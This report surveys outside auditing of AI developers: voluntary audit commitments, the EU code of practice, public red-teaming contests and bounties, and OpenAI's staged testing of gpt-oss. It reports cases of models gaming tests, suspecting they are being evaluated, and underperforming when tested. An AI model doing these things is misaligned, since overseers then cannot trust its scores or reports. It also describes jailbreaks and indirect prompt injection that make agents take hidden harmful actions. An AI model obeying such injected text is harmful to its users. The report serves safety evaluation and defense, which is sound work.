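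The reported commitments do not give auditors a right to see a model's internals, its training records or the company's incident logs. They also do not specify an outside standard for the audits or require anyone to publish the results. A company could hire a firm with no experience of language models, show it a set of policy documents, keep the firm's report private and still meet the December deadline.

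### Checking procedures and testing models

In a procedural audit, the auditor checks whether a company followed its own rules for running tests, recording results and getting approvals. In a technical audit, the auditor tests whether the model itself is dangerous, which it can be even if the company followed all of its rules.

Suppose a company's rules require extra safeguards if a model completes more than 30% of the steps in a simulated cyberattack. The rules limit each attempt to 10 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The model completes 25% of the steps, staff record the result correctly, and the company releases the model without extra safeguards. A procedural auditor would find that the company had followed its rules.

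A real attacker might let the model work longer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. The same relative gain would take the imaginary company's model from 25% to almost 40%, well above the company's threshold. A technical auditor could discover this by repeating the test with more tokens, but a procedural auditor would notice only if the audit standard required the company to justify its budget.

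Closer examination can also lower an estimate. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Its staff then reviewed the model's work and found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Excluding these cut the estimate to about six hours. An auditor who confirmed only that METR had followed its scoring rules would have accepted the higher figure.

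A second look sometimes leaves a score unchanged but makes it less reassuring. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning text contained clear signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. The good result may therefore be weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

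Procedural audits cover things that no test of a model can show. An auditor who reads logs and interviews staff can learn whether anyone responds to alarms, whether the company tests models that it uses only internally, and whether an engineer's warning reached the board. Good procedures also carry over to the next model, while a test result applies to one version. Desai points to a new service from the AICPA, an American accountants' body, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter.

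Whether the accord requires technical tests depends on what "working" means for a control. A monitor can run as designed and still miss most attempted break-ins. To find out, an auditor would have to stage break-ins and count how many the monitor caught. Alignment is even harder to audit, since auditors have often missed flaws that researchers planted. OpenAI's playbook explicitly leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, so auditors hired this winter will start without an agreed method for one of the accord's main subjects.

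### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The code describes the outside evaluator's job in more detail. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the relevant provisions, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes what companies must publish.

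| | White House accord | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Voluntary, with no announced enforcement | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with a binding law |
| What outsiders assess | Whether the company's controls work | Whether the model poses systemic risks |
| Qualifications | Not defined | Relevant technical expertise, academic or professional |
| Access | Not defined | "Adequate" access, for example to internal activity, reasoning text and versions with the fewest safeguards |
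| Exceptions | None reported | Models already shown to be comparably safe, or no evaluator available after reasonable efforts |
| Publication | No duty reported | Companies publish summaries of their risk assessments |

The exceptions could weaken the European requirement considerably. While the code was in draft, interface, a European think tank, recommended allowing an exception only when a four-week search had failed to find a qualified assessor. The final code also exempts models that the developer can show to be comparably safe, an argument that relies partly on the developer's own judgement of the risk. The meaning of "adequate" access is also open to dispute.

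The AI Office has begun to define which evaluators count as qualified and independent. On 15 July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that evaluators should know the field in question, have the skills to test models for systemic risk, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants generally welcomed the proposal but asked for clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop limits the criteria to evaluators engaged by developers. Separate rules cover the scientific panel and the experts the Commission itself appoints.

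A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will deal with evaluators who work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for that meeting raises several questions that the accord does not settle:

- who should grade the evaluators, and whether the grades should be public
- how a developer and an evaluator should resolve disputes about the scope of the work
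- on what grounds, and for how long, a developer may delay or redact a report
- whether evaluators should be able to publish which access they received and which the developer refused
- whether individual evaluators should rotate, or wait for a time before moving between jobs

Publishing what access evaluators were refused would take little effort and would make clean reports much easier to interpret. Readers could tell whether an evaluator had searched the training records and found nothing or had never seen them.

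### Independence in practice

Current contracts show how independent outside assessors are. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. It offers all of them payment, in money or free use of its models, but some decline to be paid.

OpenAI's rule that pay never depends on the result removes the most obvious incentive to please the client, but an assessor who wants another contract still has a reason to do so. A developer can pay in full for a critical report and hire someone else next time. No excerpt addresses this pressure. Giving assessors a longer fixed term would reduce it, as would letting a regulator or an independent body choose them.

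OpenAI's stated purpose in approving reports before publication is to protect confidentiality and accuracy, but the published clauses do not limit its right of approval to those grounds or set a deadline for its decision. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the work that assessors produce with them, and the terms of the contract. An assessor would therefore need OpenAI's agreement to show outsiders the contract as evidence of its independence.

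The restrictions loosen after a model's release. Under the terms in one excerpt, researchers can use results from the public version in non-commercial publications without approval, and confidentiality ends after two years for anything that is not a trade secret. OpenAI keeps the most control over findings about models it never releases. This matters for the accord because it covers controls during training, when every model is still unreleased. The companies could give their new auditors better terms but have not committed to doing so.

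OpenAI also influences how outsiders test its models. According to the playbook, it advises evaluators on how to draw out a model's best performance and asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its coding agent. This help makes technical sense, because an evaluator who uses a model badly will underestimate it. It also does not guarantee a favourable result. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests, and the institute still found a universal jailbreak. But a developer that supplies the tools, the advice and some of the test questions can steer attention towards risks it already knows about, even unintentionally.

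The playbook's recommendations for reports would make that influence easier to see. OpenAI wants evaluators to state what claim they tested, which version of the system they used, what tools and safeguards it had, how much effort they allowed, and how they checked for misleading results. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success where possible. Even if a model succeeds in only 2% of attempts, at $20 per attempt a success costs $1,000 on average, which many criminals could afford.

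### Levels of assurance

At present, "independently audited" could mean a week of questions to a chatbot or months of work inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes replacing this single label with four AI Assurance Levels. Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited access, much as outside evaluators do now. At the highest, auditors would verify a company's claims continuously and with enough access to detect attempts to deceive them, so that governments could rely on the results in an international agreement.

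These levels would apply to audits, while the AI Office is considering public tiers for evaluators. Both matter, because even an excellent evaluator with little access can provide only a low level of assurance. Outsiders would know far more about what to expect if the accord's signatories had named a level and a date for reaching it, rather than just promising to hire an auditor.

An audit's level describes how hard the auditors looked and what they could see, but not how often they are right. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, the auditors misjudged most of the models even with deep access. A high level would be more convincing if auditors also published how often they find planted flaws.

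### Accountability or false comfort

The best argument for the accord is that it makes particular people responsible. Once an auditor has reported a failing control to a board committee, directors cannot plausibly claim that nobody told them. Regular audits could also produce records comparable across companies and years, if auditors apply similar standards and publish enough detail. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a technology auditor, calls for rules, arguing that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The author has a commercial interest in such rules, but the economic point is sound, because buyers who need only a certificate will tend to choose the cheapest acceptable audit.

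The central worry about audits that the audited company pays for is that the company can choose a lenient firm, limit the scope to risks it has already dealt with, and advertise the favourable report. Desai warns that customers may then mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Common standards would make this harder, but developers can prepare for a fixed checklist while new risks appear outside it. Auditors could reduce that problem by keeping part of each audit open-ended and changing some of the tests every time.

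Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, rejects self-regulation altogether. In remarks to NPR that Duball quotes, he argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race between developers will reduce the harm from AI. Audits cannot replace any of these, and a voluntary accord could delay them by making the problem look solved. Audits could still help, because a court or regulator needs a record of what a company knew to determine whether it ignored a danger. The accord would create such records inside six companies, but the companies have not promised to publish them or to name their auditors.

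## Open challenges: public competitions and bounties

Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own auditor. The organiser of an open challenge has much less control over who does the testing, because anyone who meets the published entry rules can take part. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest public contest of this kind up to that time. In one month, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Contests can produce evidence on this scale quickly and cheaply, but entrants look for the kinds of failure that win prizes.

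### Rules, prizes and judges

The organiser of a challenge chooses a target, publishes rules that define a failure, and offers a reward, usually money. A person or a program judges each submission, and the organiser then decides what to tell the developer and the public.

What the organiser pays for largely determines what entrants find. Paying for every success gives entrants a reason to repeat an attack that works, while paying only for a complete bypass of a safeguard gives them little reason to report a partial one.

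The hacker conference DEF CON hosted two early challenges. In 2023, visitors attacked language models from several companies. For the second event, in August 2024, the Allen Institute for AI provided its open model OLMo, with documentation that deliberately claimed more than the model could achieve. Entrants had to show that the model fell short. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people took part and prepared 200 reports in two days. They won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prizes.

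A panel asked whether each reported flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. A language model can answer the same question well one time and badly the next, so one bad answer doesn't prove a general flaw. The panel sent most reports back at the first check, usually because they gave only one example of a known kind of failure.

To keep entrants motivated, the panel introduced $50 prizes for interesting single examples and kept $500 prizes for systematic failures. Many entrants then mass-produced jailbreaks to collect $50 for each, and the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks at the end of the first day. One security engineer, frustrated at first by the changes, later demonstrated more general failures and earned $2,350.

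Most entrants attacked OLMo's safety filter. A policy researcher instead noticed that the documentation seemed to allow the model to give legal advice, and showed that the model did so readily and sometimes made things up. The institute changed the documentation to exclude legal advice. The panel could accept this unexpected finding because the rules covered any false claim about the model. But each report needed something like a small peer review, sometimes by a specialist, so the main constraint became the judges' time.

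### The 2025 competition on AI agents

Gray Swan, an American AI security company, largely avoided this bottleneck in a competition it ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. It defined each failure in advance, so software could judge most entries. According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the $171,800 in prizes.

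The competition used 22 models, some unreleased, as agents in 44 simulated settings, including one where an agent had access to patients' medical records. Entrants tried to make the agents leak confidential information, pursue forbidden goals, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions. The organisers hid the models' names and added new tasks every week. They rewarded total successes, speed and being the first to succeed, which gave entrants some reason to try unsolved tasks.

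AI systems judged the submissions, and experts from the British and American government institutes reviewed appeals. Entrants had no reason to appeal against a win, so appeals could correct wrongly rejected entries but not wrongly accepted ones. The researchers later filtered the entries with a stricter automated judge before selecting 4,700 successful attacks for a permanent test.

Entrants made every model fail repeatedly, and all the target behaviours occurred. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The researchers preferred to measure success as a share of user sessions, which gave an average rate of 12.7%. That rate was 5.7% when entrants addressed the agent directly and 27.1% when they attacked through outside material that the agent read. The prize money was less than $3 per violation.

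*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found only a limited link between a model's robustness to attacks and its size, capability or release date. GPT-4.5, for example, was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. Giving a model more time to reason helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

The success rates are only a rough guide to the models' relative robustness. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late in the competition, when entrants already knew which attacks worked on other models, and this may have made o3 look weaker than it was.

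### Later competitions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor competition that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the two government institutes. It covered only attacks hidden in outside material such as emails, web pages and code. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

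| | Spring 2025 competition | Successor, published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |

About 3% of attempts succeeded in each competition. The models, the scenarios and the definition of success had all changed, so the similar rates don't show whether agents had improved. Entrants in the later competition could also see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers would usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

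The models differed widely, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants found at least one successful attack on Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Gemini in all 37. More capable models resisted attacks slightly better overall, but the correlation between capability and attack success was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. With only 13 models, even a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected. Within the Claude family, success rates fell from 1.3% for the smallest model to 0.5% for the most capable.

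The researchers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. This suggests progress, although entrants had designed some of the attacks for the older model and none for the newer one. Attacks that had worked on the most robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that had worked on weaker models rarely worked on the most robust ones. Some replayed attacks failed even on the model they had originally worked on, so a confirmed success may not be easy to repeat.

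CAISI, which helped with the analysis, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that contests are especially useful for testing models that already resist known attacks, because participants can adapt their attacks to the current defences.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan began its largest competition yet in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios every week until 2 November. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI, one of the sponsors, lists the competition among the outside evaluations of its Beam model.

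Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in 2024, clever entrants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Developers have since made their models much more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. Fredrikson said fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. If that continues, a drop in successful attacks could mean that models are safer, or only that fewer skilled people are trying to break them.

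### A bounty and a public demonstration at Anthropic

In early 2025 Anthropic published the results of two tests of its "constitutional classifiers", filters that check what users ask a model and what it answers. The tests were meant to find out whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty for invited participants. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) adds the results of a demonstration open to the public.

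| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, from 405 invited and 800 applicants | 339 |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | About 4,700 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after grading | Automatic grading throughout |
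| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and another on the borderline |
| Paid to participants | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The invited participants and the public attacked different versions of the system, so the public did not necessarily do better. In the bounty, the invited participants attacked a prototype that would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Anthropic revised the classifiers before the public attacked them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the revised system refused 0.38 percentage points more often than a model without classifiers. A filter that lets more harmless requests through may also be easier to get past. The two groups also had different questions and feedback.

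The total number of hours spent on the bounty is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400 hours.

The length of a challenge can decide its headline result. In Anthropic's demonstration, nobody completed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the last two. If the event had lasted only five days, Anthropic would have reported no complete success on the same system.

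The bounty's headline result also left out partial successes. Simon Willison objected on his personal blog to the goal of a single universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. Anthropic did pay for partial results. None of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's, but nine met that standard on more than six. No report had answers about as detailed as the unprotected model's on more than five questions.

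Even these figures may overstate how much dangerous help people obtained. Sharma and colleagues found that participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the automated grading instead of defeating the classifiers. One participant, whose report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, had benefited from a mistake in how Anthropic installed the filter. Anthropic did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, but an attacker could have exploited the same mistake. The finding was useful because it exposed a weakness in the complete system that a test of the classifiers alone would have missed.

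Anthropic has continued to use bounties alongside selected testers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), which describes its improved classifiers, credits red teamers supported by HackerOne, as well as FAR.AI and the British and American government institutes. HackerOne also supported the first bounty.

### Vetted bounties for biology

OpenAI's biology bounty falls between an open challenge and a red team, because anyone can apply but OpenAI chooses who takes part. The first round began in July 2025 and covered ChatGPT Agent, which selected red teams had tested before its release. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the system to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team that got it to answer all ten using several jailbreaks.

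In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and raised the main reward to $50,000. The permanent programme lets researchers test each new model without waiting for another contest.

Vetting reduces the chance that a participant will misuse what they find, but it also excludes people with unusual skills but no track record. The programme's secrecy makes the results hard to check. In the 2025 round for GPT-5, OpenAI required participants to keep all their prompts, findings and communications confidential, so if it announced that nobody had won, outsiders could not tell how many people had tried or how close they had come.

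### The limits of a crowd

A large crowd includes people with varied backgrounds and makes many attempts. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, someone a company recruiting security specialists might never have considered. At DEF CON, the policy researcher found a problem that most of the hackers were not looking for.

The number of entrants can exaggerate this variety. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced their results. They identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and in four of the families, a single person had contributed every attack. The largest family contained 63 successful attacks and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers had removed exact copies submitted for the same model and scenario, but an attack counted again if its wording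 changed slightly.

A large number of successful attacks doesn't mean that entrants have found many separate weaknesses. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a related problem with automated attackers. Researchers trained one copy of a small model to resist 7,132 successful attacks from one tool, and another copy to resist 4,282 from a second tool. They then tried new attacks on 40 tasks chosen because they were easy to attack. At worst, the copy trained on more attacks failed on 19 tasks and the other copy on 11. The researchers suspect that the larger collection mostly contained rewordings of the same attacks. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four comparisons.

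In the successor competition, successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. This could mean many weaknesses remained, or that entrants were reusing the ones they had found. Organisers could learn more by grouping successes by weakness and recording how many people found each one. The overlap between entrants' findings would give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses everyone had missed, although the estimate would be less reliable if entrants shared methods, because they would not be searching independently.

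Entrants usually have limited access to the models they test. Fredrikson told Kahn that entrants on Gray Swan's public platform use only models with safeguards. The company also runs private contests, sometimes with models that lack safeguards, for vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements. Entrants can examine a model more closely when its developer has published the weights, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss contest.

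Some hazards are too dangerous to test in an open challenge, because a successful entrant would learn the information that the safeguard was supposed to protect. For its invited bounty, Anthropic chose questions whose answers it did not consider hazardous in themselves. Testers can use such questions to check whether a filter works, but not to measure how much a model would help with the most dangerous steps.

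Contests are also poorly suited to finding harms that can't be seen in a single conversation. In the successor competition, the agent had only one turn to act, so the results are weak evidence about attacks that develop over a long exchange. Entrants, like red teams, are unlikely to produce slow harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Other problems may be visible only across thousands of users. Organisers could accept reports about such harms, as the DEF CON panel accepted the one about legal advice, but judging them would take much more time.

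### Reporting flaws outside a contest

Entrants in a contest have permission to attack a particular system and know where to send their results. Someone who discovers a flaw in ordinary use may have no such permission and nowhere to report it, and may risk a suspended account or legal trouble for investigating further. In 2025, a group led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed standard flaw reports and legal protection, or a "safe harbor", for people who investigate in good faith. McGregor and colleagues had already called for a safe harbor that would also cover tests of models whose developers have no reporting programme.

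*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Most recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a person who finds a flaw affecting several developers' models often has to report it to each developer separately. Only one of the 12 gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which could be illegal to store or send even for someone who means well.

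After consulting 49 experts, the researchers built an online form that can send a standard report to several developers, security organisations and incident databases at once. People who find flaws had asked for a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. As a compromise, the form has only six required fields and adds questions depending on the type of flaw.

Legal protection has to come from developers' terms or the law, not from a standard form. The form would make reports easier to send but not necessarily quicker to judge, so if many more people used it, developers would need more staff to assess them, including specialists in fields such as law and medicine. Publishing the flaws would warn other users and developers, but McGregor and colleagues point out that it could also help attackers if the developer had not yet fixed them.

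## One model, three methods in turn: OpenAI's gpt-oss release

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. The licence lets anyone modify them. Developers can usually fix a flaw after someone reports it, but OpenAI cannot fix or recall copies that people have already downloaded, or ban the people who use them. The company used three methods in turn to look for risks. It tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model, had outside experts review that test before it decided on the release, and on release day opened a public contest to find flaws in the smaller model.

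### The worst-case test

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Those figures apply to the model as released, but an attacker can retrain it to stop refusing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI took the role of such an attacker. The assumed attacker had technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

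1. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
2. It trained one version further for biology and another for cybersecurity, using the same training software as for its own leading models.
3. It compared both versions with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold. In biology, it also compared the model with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.
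4. An internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that neither version had reached High.

In biology, High means that a model meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It did better than the expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats, but scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

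The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. On professional-level security puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for weaknesses might manage that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

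OpenAI also asked whether the release would give attackers more biological help than they could already get from open models. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites their scores as evidence that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The conclusion therefore depended partly on what other companies had released in the preceding weeks.

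OpenAI had not retrained the competing models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, an error on the side of caution. A more basic problem is that a developer could use the same argument to justify every release in a series, each only slightly more capable than the last, until open models became dangerous. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

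As a safeguard, OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology material in the training data for gpt-oss, but the model unexpectedly did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had not had this reduction. Removing the material seems to have only slightly reduced the ability that the tests measure. An attacker may also gain little by putting the material back, although Wallace and colleagues did not try this and list the omission as one way their test might have understated the danger.

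### What the reviewers saw and changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws, to review the method. According to METR (2025), the reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini. They also had a one-hour Q&A with OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, taking the reviewers' advice into account.

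By OpenAI's count, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as urgent. METR, one of the reviewers, made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The two organizations' totals are also inconsistent, because subtracting METR's from OpenAI's leaves five recommendations from the other reviewers but six urgent ones. OpenAI and METR may have counted overlapping suggestions differently.

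The most important changes concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already passed the expert baseline. METR thought this test might therefore determine whether a model counted as High, and asked for further checks on it. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test, which had overstated the models' performance, and ran all the models again. It also gave the attacker's version more practice at finding errors in procedures. To guard against models scoring well because they had seen the answers during training, OpenAI added a similar test built from procedures that experts had written down and that were not available online.

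OpenAI gave its reasons for turning down three urgent recommendations, none of which is among METR's six.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for refusing |
|---|---|
| In every test, let the model produce several answers and keep the best | Partial experiments suggested that full reruns would add little |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly | It gave a warning signal that no other test did, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope |
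| Estimate how much an open model could add by answering what closed models refuse | Closed models rarely refused the mostly harmless test questions, so the comparison would show little |

The second refusal may have mattered most, because without ProtocolQA, o3 would have been above the expert baseline on all the remaining tests in METR's comparison, and a model as capable as o3 might have counted as High. This concern is weaker because o3 and gpt-oss also scored below the expert baseline on the new test of unpublished procedures.

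Outsiders cannot settle the question because OpenAI has not published what a model must score to count as High. The choice of baseline alone can change the answer. On a test of practical knowledge that is rarely written down, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score (63%), but none beat the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question (80%). OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. Less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, it had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution. Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot check whether it applied the same standard to both.

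### Why OpenAI chose a review

OpenAI explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise to run such large training experiments. It therefore thought outsiders would be more productive reviewing its methods than attempting weaker versions of the same work. Reviewing the methods also let three sets of reviewers comment within a few weeks on an experiment that might have taken each of them months to build.

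The main objection is that the reviewers depended on OpenAI's experiments. They could point out a missing test, but they could not find out whether a different way of training the model would have made it more dangerous. OpenAI also limited their recommendations to those that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the tests or the attempt to bring out dangerous abilities, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR's task did not include judging whether OpenAI should release the weights, or considering better-funded actors, such as a biology company that retrained the model extensively for its own research and then published the retrained model.

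When OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication, it asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the confidential draft and the published paper. The passage concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear thresholds, the one urgent point that METR considered only partly addressed. METR disclosed the edit and said its conclusions had not changed, but readers cannot see the draft.

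OpenAI's argument about infrastructure applies more to training the dangerous version than to testing it. SecureBio reviewed the method and also tested a retrained gpt-oss-120b, using automated tests, design tasks and manual red teaming. OpenAI reports that SecureBio found it generally more capable than DeepSeek's model but less reliable than o3. A developer can therefore do the expensive training and give the resulting model to outsiders to test. The outsiders then don't have to rely on the developer's measurements, but they still have to trust that the developer trained the model as well as an attacker could.

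### The contest after the release

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced a contest with a $500,000 prize fund on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Entrants had three weeks, until 26 August, to find new flaws in gpt-oss-20b. The rules in *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) allowed entrants to examine the model's weights but not change them, which excluded the retraining that OpenAI had studied in its worst-case test. Suggested subjects included deception, sabotage, data leaks, misuse of tools and hiding abilities during tests.

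Each team could report up to five flaws. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere rated each flaw for severity, reach, novelty, ease of reproduction and quality of method. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries. At five flaws each, 600 entries could have contained 3,000 flaws, and seven named judges had about two weeks to assess them under the original timetable.

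Ten teams won $50,000 each. One was from University College London and Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance tools. Holistic AI (2025) reported flaws that appeared only when the model worked as an agent, with tools, memory and other agents to direct. One attack succeeded 67% of the time in that setting but never against the model alone. The result is a good reason to test whole systems, although Holistic AI sells such testing and so has an interest in that conclusion.

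*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by the participant ndurner, describes a workshop where 15 teams presented their work. Charles Ye and a teammate got past gpt-oss's instruction hierarchy, the rules about whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict, with a method that also worked on o4-mini. They then used the model's internal activity to help explain the failure. ndurner presented ways round the model's safeguards, leaks of documents supplied to the model, and signs that it underperformed when it recognised a test. According to ndurner, the judges singled out the work on underperformance for praise.

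Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, welcomed the contest but questioned its emphasis on novelty. OpenAI had not listed the flaws it already knew about or said whether it had dealt with them. Weedon, who has led red teaming at a games company, also noted the lack of emphasis on familiar harms such as misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots, and asked how the findings would lead to changes. Rewarding novelty suits a search for unknown risks because it discourages hundreds of reports of the same jailbreak, but it gives entrants little reason to show that a known flaw is worse than the developer thinks.

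Weedon's question about changes still has no clear answer. OpenAI promised to publish a report and a set of tests based on confirmed findings, but does not appear to have published either. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models, released in October 2025, that were trained from gpt-oss to label content according to a written policy. It is not known whether any contest entry influenced these models.

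### What the order changed

The reviewers gave their advice before OpenAI ran the final experiment, when it could still add data or correct a test without repeating costly training, but they had seen results only for o4-mini. METR later checked the published paper on gpt-oss and published its own account 11 weeks after the release. The reviewers' advice improved the test, but there is no public evidence that it changed the decision, because OpenAI has not said what it would have concluded from the original version of the test.

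The contest could not affect the decision. OpenAI could have run one earlier by letting entrants use the model online without downloading it, as the organisers of Gray Swan's 2025 competition did with unreleased models. But entrants could not then have studied the model's internal activity, as Ye's team did to help explain its result. OpenAI could also have held an online contest before the release and a second one afterwards.

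The late contest weakened the case for release less than it might seem. The worst-case test had assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals, so another jailbreak would not undermine its conclusion. A better way of bringing out the model's knowledge of biology could have, but the contest rules did not invite entrants to retrain the model to find one. The flaws that entrants did find matter most to people who build products on gpt-oss and do not want outsiders to take control of those products.

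| Finding | Stage | Could another stage have made it? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training did not bring the larger model to High | Worst-case test | No. The reviewers trained no models, and the contest rules barred retraining |
| Reducing the biology data had no clear effect on test scores | Worst-case test | Probably not, since it required a version of o4-mini that did not refuse |
| An important biology test overstated performance | Corrected after METR asked for checks | OpenAI could have found it alone, and may already have known |
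| The criteria for High were unclear | Review | Yes. Any careful reader could have noticed, but METR could press OpenAI for an answer |
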